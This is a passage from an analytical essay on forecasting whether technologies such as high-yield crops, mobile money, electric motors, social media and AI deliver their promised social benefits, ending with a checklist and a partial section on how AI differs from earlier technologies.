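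Breeders in Mexico and the Philippines had developed short, stiff-stemmed wheat and rice. These plants put more of their energy into grain and stayed upright when farmers used a lot of fertiliser, whereas older, taller varieties fell over. The seeds spread fast, partly because farmers could save them and share them with neighbours. Within about 12 years of their release in 1965, the new wheats covered two-thirds of the wheat land in Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Pakistan.

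Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, estimated the effect in 90 developing countries in two steps. They first compared the yields of crops that already had improved varieties with the yields of crops that didn't, within the same country and year. They could do this because international research centres released improved varieties of different crops at different times, such as rice and wheat in the 1960s and lentils and chickpeas in the 1980s. Bad weather or a new tractor factory would affect both groups of crops, so the comparison removes most of that influence.

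They then asked how much each country stood to gain, given what its farmers grew beforehand. Suppose that improved varieties raise rice yields by 50% and cassava yields by 10%. A country whose harvest was 60% rice and 40% cassava would have an expected gain of

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%.

In a country with the opposite mix, the expected gain would be only 26%. Gollin and colleagues compared countries with larger and smaller expected gains to estimate the seeds' effect on whole economies.

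"Two Blades of Grass: The Impact of the Green Revolution" found that new crop varieties raised food-crop yields in developing countries by 44% between 1965 and 2010. If the Green Revolution had come ten years later, income per person in these countries would have been 17% lower in 2010, and they would have had 223 million more people, because families had fewer children as they grew richer. The smaller share of dependants accounts for about a fifth of the income gain. Higher yields also reduced the amount of land used for farming.

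The yield estimate is more secure than the income estimate, because many of the countries that depended on rice and wheat are in Asia, where governments also changed their economic policies during these decades. Gollin and colleagues argue that breeders chose crops for reasons unrelated to any country's growth prospects, and if anything focused on countries at risk of famine. This is a good answer to the suspicion that breeders favored countries already likely to grow, but rice-growing countries might still have prospered for other reasons. Gollin and colleagues are also wary of a more dramatic figure in their paper, that incomes today might be only half as high without the Green Revolution.

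Using data on about 600,000 births, von der Goltz and colleagues (2020) estimated that the new crop varieties also reduced infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points, from a starting level of 18%.

### Mobile money in Kenya

M-PESA, a Kenyan service that lets people send money by text message, began as a plan to offer small loans. In 2000 the British aid ministry gave the telephone company Vodafone £1 million to widen access to financial services. Customers mostly wanted to send money to relatives, so Vodafone launched M-PESA as a money transfer service in 2007. Within a decade at least one person in 96% of Kenyan households used it. Customers deposit and withdraw cash through some 110,000 local agents, in a country with only 2,700 cash machines.

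By 2008 newspapers were asking whether mobile phones could end global poverty. Suri and Jack (2016), in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, estimated that M-PESA had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of Kenyan households, out of extreme poverty. They counted how many new agents had opened within a kilometre of each household between 2008 and 2010, then compared the living standards in 2014 of neighbours with more and fewer new agents. They treated the agent network's rapid early growth as a natural experiment, arguing that agents had spread more or less haphazardly in those years, and checked that places with fast growth had not been richer beforehand.

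The largest gains were in households headed by women. Those with six new agents nearby consumed about 18.5% more per person than those with none. But when Suri and Jack measured the change in each household's consumption since 2008, they found no significant effect for households overall and a small negative one for those headed by men. They had also lost touch with 35% of the households outside Nairobi, and they dropped Nairobi from the survey after 2011.

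Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019), in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, rejected the poverty estimate. Some of their objections are weak. Households with few or no new agents served as a control group, though they wrote that the study had none. They also suggested that agents went where customers were rich, a possibility Suri and Jack had tested for. Gubbins, in *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study*, found that the tests mostly held up, except that agents had spread faster where more people already had bank accounts.

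Their objection about displaced trade is stronger. Suri and Jack estimated that M-PESA had led 185,000 women to take up business or retail work, but a new shop may take its customers from an old one. Suppose a woman near several M-PESA agents opens a stall and earns 100 shillings a day, all of it taken from a stall further from the agents. The study would compare a household that had gained 100 shillings with one that had lost 100, and find a benefit of 200, although the area had gained nothing. Bateman and colleagues also point to debts from instant phone loans, which a study of consumption could easily miss.

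A columnist in Business Daily, a Kenyan newspaper, defended the study because it had passed peer review and nobody had disproved it. Neither point addresses the objection about displaced trade. Trials elsewhere are more helpful, though their results differ. In rural Uganda, researchers randomly chose where new agents would open. Families who received money from relatives saved on travel, but VoxDev's *The impact of mobile money on poor rural households* reports only limited wider effects on the average household. In Bangladesh, training families with migrant relatives to use mobile money reduced poverty.

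For *Is Mobile Money Changing Rural Africa?*, Batista and Vicente (2023) brought mobile money to randomly chosen villages in Mozambique that had never had it. Villagers farmed less, moved away more often and received more money from those who had left. J-PAL's *Digital financial services to improve formalized access and inclusion* puts the rise in household spending at 35% in the first year and 24% in the second.

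Earlier work by Jack and Suri found that families with M-PESA could keep up their spending after an illness or a bad harvest because relatives sent help, while families without it had to cut back. An independent reanalysis, *Mobile money, risk sharing and transaction costs* (2019), confirmed this. Mobile money therefore very probably protects families from such setbacks, but the figure of 194,000 households comes from one study and could be far too high.

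### Electric motors in factories

Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but by 1900 American factories had gained little from electricity, even though it looked like the obvious future of industry. The economic historian Paul David explained why in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electric motors still provided less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power at the turn of the century and did not provide half until about 1920. Manufacturing productivity then grew by roughly 5% a year through the 1920s, much faster than in earlier decades.

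The delay was partly due to the design of factory buildings. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to each machine. Owners built these factories several storeys high to keep the machines close to the engine. The first owners to electrify often just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

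The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Owners could then build single-story factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But few wanted to tear down a factory that still made money, so many waited until they needed a new one.

David compared industries and found that growth in the use of electric motors could account for about half of the speed-up in productivity. This evidence is weaker than that from the water studies, because no outside event determined which industries bought motors. The industries with the most to gain presumably bought them first, and other things also changed in the 1920s.

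David was responding to a puzzle about computers. The economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David suggested waiting, and American productivity growth did pick up from about 1995. But it slowed again around 2005, so computers did not bring a lasting return to faster growth.

People whose technology has so far disappointed often cite the example of electric motors, but it can be used to excuse almost any failure. After ten years, the Peruvian laptops had still not proved useful. David's explanation of the forty-year delay is more useful than the delay itself, because it identifies what had to change. Anyone who expects similarly late benefits from another technology should be able to name its equivalent of the single-storey factory and show that people have begun to build it.

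### The internet and democracy

In the 1990s the internet's promoters expected it to improve nearly everything. TIME's *What 1990s Internet History Tells Us About the AI Boom* (2025) recalls Bill Clinton's claim that it would improve education and widen access to health care, and Bill Gates's prediction that it would enrich culture and leisure. The political promises were bolder. Al Gore, then vice president, told a conference in Buenos Aires in 1994 that he saw "a new Athenian Age of democracy" coming. Nicholas Negroponte, who later founded One Laptop per Child, predicted in 1997 that the internet would bring world peace. He said that in twenty years, children who could learn about other countries with a click "are not going to know what nationalism is".

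His deadline passed in 2017, shortly after nationalist campaigns had won major votes in Britain and the United States. Most indices of democracy also show a worldwide decline since about 2010, while billions of people were coming online. This shows that the promise was broken, but not that the internet was to blame, because nobody knows how democracy would have fared without it.

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2023) systematically reviewed 496 studies of digital media and democracy. They found that digital media tended to increase political participation and knowledge, especially in newer and weaker democracies. They also found links with lower trust in institutions, more support for populists and more polarisation, particularly in established democracies. Most of the studies measured only correlations, but a couple of dozen had designs that could support causal claims, and their findings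 broadly agreed with the rest.

These effects are hard to add up because some may be good in one country and bad in another. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) used the staggered spread of fast mobile internet across 116 countries between 2008 and 2017 to study how it affected people's approval of their government. Approval fell as the signal reached a region, but only where the government did not censor the internet. It fell partly because people became more aware of corruption. Lower trust in a corrupt government may be what Gore hoped for, but in Europe the spread of mobile internet also increased the vote for populist parties.

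Access also did less than the promoters assumed. Chen and Yang (2019) gave randomly chosen students in Beijing free tools to get around China's censorship. Free access alone barely changed how much sensitive political news they read. Students read more, and changed their views, only when the researchers also spent several months encouraging them to visit foreign news sites.

### Social media

Facebook's stated mission for many years was to make the world "more open and connected". It succeeded by number of users, reaching about three billion people a month. Two kinds of study have looked at whether those people are better off for using it.

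In the first kind of study, researchers pay people to stop using social media. Allcott and colleagues (2020) recruited about 2,700 American users before the 2018 elections and paid a random group to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Those who left gained about an hour a day, which they spent partly with friends and family and partly watching television alone. They knew less about the news and held less polarised views. Their reported well-being improved by 0.09 SD. In a much larger trial before the 2020 election, leaving Facebook improved users' emotional state by 0.06 SD and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04 SD. These effects are small, and they are in the opposite direction to the promised benefits.

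The second kind uses Facebook's early history. Between 2004 and 2006 the company opened the site to one group of American colleges after another. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) matched the dates for 775 colleges with student mental health surveys that began before Facebook existed. After a college got Facebook, its students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations compared with students at colleges that did not have it yet. The most selective colleges got Facebook first, but the comparison relies on changes within each college, so lasting differences between colleges would not distort it. A bigger limitation is that Facebook in 2005 had no phone app and no algorithm choosing what people saw.

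Facebook makes people slightly less happy, yet the typical user in the 2020 study wanted about $100 to give it up for four weeks. An economist would normally take that amount as proof of a large benefit. Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found a likely explanation by asking American college students about TikTok. On average, students wanted $59 to leave it for a month while their classmates stayed, but they would have paid $28 to have everyone at their college leave, themselves included. Many of them were apparently on TikTok mainly because everyone else was. A technology can therefore spread to nearly everyone, with no government promoting it, and still leave many of its users worse off.

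### Why this group of technologies flatters new ones

The bias from counting only technologies that spread can be large. Suppose that 200 inventors promise to change society, that 20 of their inventions spread widely, and that 12 of those bring large benefits. The success rate among technologies that spread is 60%, but the success rate among the promises is

(20 ÷ 200) × (12 ÷ 20) = 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%.

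The numbers are invented, but the multiplication applies to any new technology.

A technology that succeeded famously in one place may have failed elsewhere. By the end of 2015, according to Suri and Jack, companies were running 271 mobile money services in 93 countries, but customers had recently used only a third of the accounts. M-PESA, the service that succeeded in Kenya, closed in South Africa in 2016 for lack of users. Researchers study Kenya because the service worked there, so a forecast for another country based on Kenya's results will probably be too optimistic.

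People who list great inventions also tend to leave out the harmful ones. Machine-rolled cigarettes spread around the world and killed about 100 million people in the 20th century. Leaded petrol spread almost as widely after the 1920s and damaged children's brains for decades before governments banned it. Both made money and pleased their customers, at least for a while. A fair list of technologies that spread across whole societies would include them along with penicillin.

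### Why trials and history disagree

Most trials affect only a few people, which makes them reliable but hides some of the largest benefits. A trial that gave improved rice seeds to 50 villages would show that those farmers harvest more. It would not show cheaper rice in the cities, because 50 villages cannot change the national price, and it would not show farm workers leaving for new factories. Gollin and colleagues attribute much of the gain in income to this movement of workers.

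Benefits can also reach the control group. A vaccine protects unvaccinated neighbours by slowing the spread of disease, so comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people understates the vaccine's benefit. The seeds would have caused a similar problem, because farmers give them to their neighbours.

Most trials also end within a few years. The 44% rise in yields took 45 years, and breeders kept releasing better varieties throughout, so a trial in 1965 could have measured only the effect of the first seeds.

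The true benefit can also be smaller than a trial suggests. Crépon and colleagues (2013) tested a French scheme that helped young graduates look for work, giving help to a larger share of job seekers in some towns than in others. Those who got help found jobs faster, but partly at the expense of those who didn't. In Kenya, by contrast, Egger and colleagues (2022) gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households in randomly chosen villages. The recipients spent the money locally, and families who had received nothing became better off too. The researchers could detect these effects in both trials because they varied how many people in an area got help, as well as which people did.

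| Evidence | What it can support | What it may miss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of individuals or households | The early effect on people who get the technology while others do not | Prices, neighbours and later decades | Deactivating Facebook |
| Trial of whole areas | Effects on neighbours and local markets as well | National changes and later decades | Cash grants in Kenya |
| Natural experiment | Effects on large populations over many years, if the timing was close to accidental | Other causes that happened to follow the same timing | Water filtration, high-yield crops |
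| History | Whether a large benefit is possible, and what else had to change | How often such technologies succeed, and their exact share of the credit | Electric motors in factories |

Two kinds of evidence on rural electricity seem to conflict. The Kenyan trial found no meaningful gains from connecting households to the grid. Lipscomb, Mobarak and Barham (2013) found large gains in Brazil between 1960 and 2000, in house prices and in an index of income, health and education. To separate the effect of electricity from that of wealth, they used the slope and flow of rivers to predict where engineers could cheaply build dams.

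Both results may be right. The Kenyan trial connected scattered homes to an existing grid nearby and followed them for less than three years. In Brazil, electricity came to whole counties, including their factories and farms, and people had decades to adapt or move there. A charity deciding whether to pay for household connections next year should give more weight to the Kenyan trial, whereas a government planning a grid for the next forty years has more to learn from Brazil.

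## Why fixes fell short and how to spot it beforehand

To judge whether a promise is better or worse than the average for its kind, a forecaster needs to know why earlier ones failed. Failures are easy to explain afterwards, but an explanation is useful for forecasting only if it can be put as a question that someone could have answered before the technology was introduced.

### Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules

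In 2008, science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and economist Richard Nelson published three rules in *Nature* for telling which social problems a technology can fix. They compared vaccinating children with teaching them to read. Researchers have studied both at length, but vaccination has improved far more.

The first rule is that the technology must largely embody the cause-and-effect relationship connecting the problem to its solution. A vaccine contains almost everything needed to prevent the disease, so the nurse who gives it doesn't need exceptional skill. According to Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, Sarewitz and Nelson noted that vaccination succeeds even in America's "notoriously dysfunctional health care system". A reading book contains much less of what is needed to teach a child to read, and the rest depends on the teacher, the child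 and the home.

The second rule is that people must be able to judge a fix's results by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria. Doctors, parents, schools, insurers and regulators can work together on vaccination because they can all see whether children still catch measles. Vaccines have always had opponents, but their results are hard to dispute. Sarewitz and Nelson found no method of teaching reading that had won such lasting acceptance, and no compelling evidence that reading instruction had become more effective over a century.

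The third rule is that research helps most when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists. Long before anyone understood immunity, Jenner had a working vaccine that later researchers could build on. Teaching has no equivalent, and Nelson's slides, *The uneven evolution of human know how*, describe education as a technology with a "weak core". Its results depend on skill and dedication, and strict routines often make those results worse.

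Sarewitz and Nelson may be too pessimistic about reading. Mississippi rose from near the bottom of the American states in fourth-grade reading to above the national average after it reformed its teaching in 2013. But the reform combined phonics with teacher training, coaches and a rule that made weak readers repeat a grade, which fits their broader point that progress is much harder when it depends on training and incentives. They wanted funders to keep supporting work on such problems, but to describe it as a long search with a significant chance of failure and stop advertising it as a fix.

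Sarewitz and Nelson also made a recommendation that later readers can check. Hill reports in *Three rules for technological fixes* that they applied the rules to climate change and favored research on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-emission energy. Presumably they reasoned that such a machine directly removes the cause of the problem, and that anyone can measure how many tonnes it removes.

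Capturing carbon dioxide from the air looks like a poor choice so far. Scientific American's *Carbon-Reduction Plans Rely on Tech That Doesn’t Exist* describes the Orca plant in Iceland, which its promoters called the world's biggest. It captured about 4,000 tons a year at $600 to $1,000 a ton, so offsetting Microsoft's 2021 emissions would have taken some 3,500 such plants. Larger plants have opened since, but wind and solar power grew from about 1% of the world's electricity in 2008 to about 15% in 2024. None of the three rules covers cost. Carbon dioxide is so thinly spread in air that separating a tonne takes at least 133 kilowatt-hours, a figure anyone could have calculated in 2008. MIT puts this at about three times the minimum for power-station exhaust.

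### Turning the rules into a score

*A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* (Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, 2016) tries to make the rules more exact. It first points out that a technology can satisfy all three and still fail, or break them and succeed. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery with no theory behind him and no standard design to improve. The paper therefore treats the rules as a way to screen out unpromising routes.

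In their method, experts give a technology a score p between 0 and 1 on each rule. For a cautious decision maker, the formulas are

g = 3p² − 2p³ for each rule,

overall score = cube root of (g₁ × g₂ × g₃).

The first formula lowers poor scores and raises good ones, so 0.2 becomes 0.104 and 0.8 becomes 0.896, while 0.5 stays the same. The second formula multiplies the scores, so a zero on any rule makes the total zero. That is hard to reconcile with their own example of Volta's battery, which might have scored zero.

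Almudi and colleagues used the formula to compare five ways of storing electricity for a power grid. Batteries scored highest, at 0.50, followed by pumped hydropower at 0.36, and the other three scored below 0.2. But they doubted that any of the five would solve the problem, and called batteries on that scale "physically unfeasible". By 2024, California alone had more than ten gigawatts of batteries on its grid. The formula ranked the right technology first, but Almudi and colleagues, who chose the scores themselves, were much too pessimistic about how widely it could be used.

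### Missing complements

A complement is something a technology needs in order to help, such as trained staff, money, electricity or trust. *Inputs, Incentives, and Complementarities in Education* (Mbiti, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of a missing complement in 350 Tanzanian schools. Some schools received grants, some received bonuses for teachers whose pupils did well, and some received both. After two years, the grants alone had not raised test scores, and there was some evidence that the bonuses alone had. Together they raised scores by significantly more than the sum of their separate effects. A trial of the grants alone would have suggested that extra money does not help schools.

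Technologies often need several complements at once. Suppose a diagnostic tool in a rural clinic requires electricity, an internet connection, a working device, a trained nurse and the right drug in stock, and that each is available 80% of the time. If the shortages are unrelated, all five are available only

0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time.

The figure would be higher if the same clinics lacked everything, but then those clinics would get almost no benefit.

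Before a launch, a forecaster can list everything the technology needs to work and ask who will supply and pay for each item. In Peru, the laptops came without internet access, and the training did not improve teachers' computer skills. A budget line for technicians is evidence that support is planned, unlike the hope that teachers will adapt.

### Amplification

Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist, helped found Microsoft's research lab in India and worked on many projects that used technology to help poor people. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that few had made a real difference, and that those few were run by capable and committed organisations. Where the organisation was dysfunctional, the quality of the technology did not matter.

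Toyama (2011), in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, turned this observation into a theory that technology multiplies the abilities and aims people already have but cannot supply missing ones. If a tool increases exam passes by 20%, a school with 60 passes will have 72 and a school with 10 will have 12, so the gap between them will grow from 50 to 60.

Toyama gives three reasons why the better-off tend to gain more. They can afford better equipment, they can do more with the same equipment, and they may want to use it differently. He illustrates the second reason by imagining an academic and a poor farmer who each have a day and an internet connection to raise money for charity. The academic would almost certainly raise more, because of education and contacts. On the third, he notes that villagers with access to a computer mostly play games and watch films, and tired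 office workers do much the same.

The theory also accounts for some successes. In *Can Technology End Poverty?*, Toyama (2010) accepts the evidence that mobile phones made some markets in poor countries work better. Traders there already wanted a good price and knew how to bargain.

However, it is easy to explain any result by amplification after the fact, by deciding that the successful organisations must have been good ones. To test the theory, someone has to rate the organisations before the results are known, perhaps by staff turnover and record with earlier projects. If the theory is right, the same technology should help most where the ratings are highest.

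It also has exceptions. Mindspark, the Indian teaching software, helped the weakest pupils most relative to similar pupils without it, and Dhaka's automatic chlorine devices required no skill of the families who drank the water. Designers can sometimes make a tool that works despite what its users lack. A forecaster should therefore ask how much the tool requires of its users, as well as how able they are.

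### Solving a step that was not the bottleneck

A technology can do its job perfectly and still change little if something else limits the result. Suppose a patient waits two days for a doctor to read a scan and then 28 days for an operation. Software that reads the scan instantly cuts the total wait from 30 days to 28, or about 7%, and no further improvement to the software can shorten it.

A forecaster can imagine that the step a technology improves has become free and instant, then estimate how much the final outcome would change. In Kenya, rural households that received free grid connections still used very little electricity, so the connection fee was not the only obstacle. Most could probably afford few appliances.

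An even better check is to see how people are doing when the step is already easy for them, but this comparison can be badly misleading. In surveys, families who cooked with gas were healthier, which made smoke look like the bottleneck. But those families were also richer, and the trial of free gas stoves did not find the expected gains. The result of a trial that removed the supposed bottleneck, even on a small scale, deserves more weight than any survey.

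### Success on a proxy outcome

The easiest proxies to meet are counts of what a product offers. For *LLMs in the Real World*, Court, Downing and Elsner (2026) visited an emergency call centre in Ohio that had introduced AI translation for text messages to 911. The service advertised 55 languages, and the software company said its purpose was to get help faster to people who speak little English, but nobody was measuring whether it did.

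The visitors tried the software in two of those languages, Nepali and Arabic. It recognised Nepali only in its traditional script, but most local Nepali speakers text in the Latin alphabet, and one of the visitors did not know how to use a Nepali keyboard. It was meant to handle only formal standard Arabic, which people rarely use in texts. The city already had human interpreters for voice calls, and used them for about 4,000 of its 670,000 calls in 2024. A fair evaluation would compare the software with those interpreters, but Court and colleagues note that people often compare machine translation with no help at all.

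Other proxies are intermediate steps toward the benefit, and these are more persuasive. The four-country gas stove trial greatly reduced the smoke women breathed, and families used the stoves consistently. Yet Younger and colleagues found no significant fall in maternal complications in *Effects of a LPG stove and fuel intervention on adverse maternal outcomes*. They suggest that the stoves may have arrived too late in pregnancy. For deaths among newborns, *Effects of a liquefied petroleum gas stove intervention on stillbirth, congenital anomalies* gives a relative risk of 0.99, with a range from 0.54 to 1.85, so the trial could not rule out a large change in either direction.

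Some proxies deserve trust, such as the number of children vaccinated against measles, which decades of evidence connect to the number who die. So a forecaster can look for earlier trials in which a change in the proxy was followed by a change in the benefit. If there are none, the forecaster can ask the promoters what result, measured on the benefit itself, they would accept as a failure.

### Loss of effect at scale

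Small trials often have dedicated staff and face little opposition. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when a government takes over an intervention that worked in earlier trials, in this case providing an extra teacher on a short-term contract. Of 192 state primary schools, 64 were randomly assigned a teacher through the charity World Vision, 64 got one through the government, and 64 got none. The charity and the government used the same contracts.

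Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations under the charity, while the effect under the government was significantly smaller and indistinguishable from zero. The luck that inflates many first results cannot explain this gap, since both versions ran at the same time. The government estimate calls for some caution, though, because it depends on adjusting for the somewhat higher scores its schools happened to start with.

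Part of the explanation is administrative. J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning* reports that the charity's teachers were present 73% of the time, compared with 63% for the government's, and that the government's teachers waited longer for late pay. The rest is political. Four months into the trial, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for these teachers, who got them within a year. The government's teachers in the trial were not part of that deal, but they were less likely than the charity's to believe that their jobs depended on how well they taught.

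Bold and colleagues also varied pay and management. The 16 schools that combined higher pay with training for the parents' committee gained about 0.4 standard deviations. Some versions also worked under the government, but it did not adopt them nationally.

Governments can run some programmes well at scale, such as deworming, which Bold and colleagues mention. A pill probably loses less of its effectiveness in a large bureaucracy than an employment contract does, because it works without a supervisor and threatens nobody's job. A forecaster should therefore find out who ran the pilot, who will run the full programme, and who would object only once it grew large. The most useful evidence is a trial conducted by the organisation that will run the full programme.

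### Harms and changed behaviour

People may respond to a technology in ways that cancel its benefit. Nicolaou and colleagues warn of "fuel stacking", in which families buy a clean stove but keep using the old one. Suppose a new stove gives off 90% less smoke per meal and a family cooks a quarter of its meals on it. Smoke falls by only

0.25 × 90% ≈ 23%.

The laboratory figure of 90% would still be correct. The forces Stevenson calls stabilisers can have a similar effect by returning people to their old path once the help stops.

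In other cases the gain is real but comes from someone else's loss. A stall near a mobile money agent may take customers from a stall further away. Robodebt's managers counted false debts as savings, but any money they recovered on those debts came from people who did not owe it.

Promoters seldom look for these losses, so the forecaster has to. It helps to list everyone the technology affects, including people who never chose it, and to ask whether they can refuse it. Evaluators can then measure whole households or districts instead of only the users. They should also keep measuring after the novelty wears off, since the early benefit of the mud stoves in Orissa had largely disappeared by the second year.

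### A checklist and six old cases

The rules and failure patterns together give eight questions. The table applies them to three successes and three failures, using what people could reasonably have known at the date shown. For M-PESA, the promise is that mobile money would reduce poverty.

| Question | Smallpox vaccine, 1967 | Chlorine devices in Dhaka, 2015 | M-PESA, 2007 | Laptops in Peru, 2008 | Gas stoves, 2018 | Robodebt, 2016 |
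|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the technology itself produce the benefit? | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Will someone measure that benefit, by a criterion that critics accept? | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does a version already work somewhere? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Are the complements in place? | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Do users have the ability and the wish to use it as intended? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
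| Is this step the bottleneck? | Yes | Unclear | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Has it worked under the organisation that will run it? | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear | No |
| Will the gain outlast harms and changed behaviour? | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of "yes" answers | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 0 |

If five or more "yes" answers count as a forecast of success, the checklist is right about the vaccine, the chlorine, the laptops and Robodebt. It is wrong about the gas stoves, which failed despite seven "yes" answers. Two of those answers, on cause and bottleneck, relied on surveys of families who had chosen their own fuel. A stricter scorer would mark both as unclear, but the remaining five would still forecast success.

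M-PESA scores no better on the checklist than the laptops. That low score may be fair for the promise of reducing poverty, because the estimate that M-PESA lifted 194,000 households out of poverty is doubtful. But the checklist covers only promised benefits, so it misses the one with the best evidence, which nobody had promised: relatives could send help after an illness or a bad harvest.

The answer on complements was also misleading. In 2007 Kenya had almost none of the agents that M-PESA needed, but shopkeepers could earn commission by becoming agents, so the network grew quickly. A missing complement is a smaller problem when someone can make money by supplying it. Its absence may also delay the benefit rather than prevent it, as happened with electric motors, which would have failed the checklist in 1900.

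### Testing the checklist on new cases

Four right out of six is weak evidence, because tossing a coin for each case would do at least that well about a third of the time. Adding a question about commissions and raising the pass mark to eight for anything that burns fuel would improve the score, but only by fitting the test more closely to these six cases.

The danger grows with the number of questions a person tries. A question that has nothing to do with success, and gets "yes" half the time, has a 1 in 64 chance of getting "yes" for all three successes and "no" for all three failures. Among 100 such questions, the chance that at least one sorts the cases perfectly is

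1 − (63 ÷ 64)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 79%.

Almudi and colleagues have a similar problem with their other example, the 19th-century dye industry. Their formula gives synthetic dyes 0.90 and natural dyes 0.18, but they chose the scores they fed into it knowing which had won. Their comparison of storage technologies is a better test because nobody yet knew which would win.

A proper test would set the questions and the pass mark first. The cases should come from a complete list, such as every new trial that a funder starts in a given year, so that nobody can choose convenient ones. Two people would then score each programme separately, using only documents written before it began. If they often disagreed, the questions would be too vague to use. When the trials ended, a researcher would compare the results of high-scoring and low-scoring programmes, preferably by the size of the effect, since a small trial can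 miss a real benefit.

Such a test needs many cases. Suppose 35% of high-scoring trials and 11% of low-scoring trials show a benefit, for an average of 23%, the rate found in the English and American school trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researcher would need about 47 trials in each group. A large education funder could supply them within several years, but technologies that spread across whole societies are too rare to test this way.

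Until someone has run this test, a forecaster should use the checklist to adjust the forecast only slightly from the base rate. If 23% of similar programmes have shown a benefit, a good set of answers might justify a forecast of 30% or 35%, and a bad set 15%. A single "no" may be more useful than the total, because it shows what the promoters would have to change.

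## How far AI differs from earlier technologies

The checklist describes how earlier technologies fell short, and AI may not fall short in the same ways. People who expect AI to do better often argue that it is different, but that claim is too broad to use in a forecast because it combines at least five narrower ones: that AI can supply skilled labour, adapt to each user, spread through existing phones and networks, make evaluation cheaper, and do research. If true, each would remove a different cause of past failures, so a forecaster should judge them separately.

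### Supplying skilled labour

Many earlier fixes needed trained people who weren't available, but AI might supply some of the training itself. AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the group that wrote the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, argues that AI fits into work much as a junior colleague does, so a lawyer can consult it like a paralegal. In the 2010s, a hospital that wanted software to predict sepsis had to buy it, connect it to its records and train its doctors, whereas doctors who want a chatbot's opinion can just ask for it. AI Futures cites a study, now about two years old, in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals arranging it.

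The best reply is that much skilled work requires a person to be physically present. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Kording and Marinescu (2025) class surgery and classroom teaching as physical work even though both demand a lot of thought. A rural nurse with a good chatbot may diagnose more accurately, but someone still has to draw the blood and restock the drugs. AI therefore helps most where the missing skill was knowing what to do.

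### Adapting to each user

Unlike a textbook, which is the same for every pupil, a chatbot responds to the question each one asks. People also find their own uses for it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over time, people use ChatGPT more often and for a broader range of tasks. This flexibility could prevent failures in which a tool doesn't suit the people who receive it.

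Earlier software such as Mindspark also adapted to pupils, so its trials already include some of the benefits of adaptation. A forecaster who starts from those trials and then adds a bonus because AI adapts counts the same advantage twice. An AI tutor deserves extra credit only for what Mindspark could not do, such as discussing a pupil's reasoning. A chatbot also adapts to what people ask of it, so they may use it for purposes its promoters did not intend.

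### Spreading through existing phones and networks

AI has reached many people quickly. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's working-age people, about a billion people, used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. The estimates cover 147 economies (MediaPost, *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls*, 2026).

The spread is uneven, however. According to a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix, 凤凰网's *微软报告* (2026), use averaged 28.8% in the richer Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, and the gap was widening. The worldwide figure had risen by about one percentage point since the previous quarter. At that pace, half of working-age people would be using AI after

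(50 − 18.8) ÷ 1 ≈ 31 quarters, or nearly eight years.

That is only a rough guide, because adoption is rarely steady. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions among the obstacles in poorer countries. Most of these also held back earlier technologies. Diego-Rosell's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (2026) reports a Gallup survey of 37 countries that found more optimism than concern overall but wide variation in both trust and use.

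People also disagree about whether AI is spreading unusually fast. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, whereas personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. Microsoft puts American use in 2026 at only 33%, presumably because it counts users differently. But a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and most people used AI so little that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a meeting of historians that people are taking up the technology "in the most normal way imaginable".

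AI Futures replies that hours of use are a poor measure, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. This is a good argument about how soon AI will affect software companies or armies, but it is less relevant to social benefits because the people a fix is meant to help are often among the last to get it.

### Making evaluation cheaper

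Some weak technologies survived because people checked their effects too late or not at all. AI could reduce the work of checking by reading records, coding interviews and rerunning other people's analyses. The data errors in the American water study went unnoticed for over a decade, but software might have found them within a day.

The published evidence for this claim is thin. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, cites a benchmark that asked AI systems to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, split into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best system managed 21% of the tasks. Models have improved greatly since then, so it seems reasonable to expect AI to check published results routinely.

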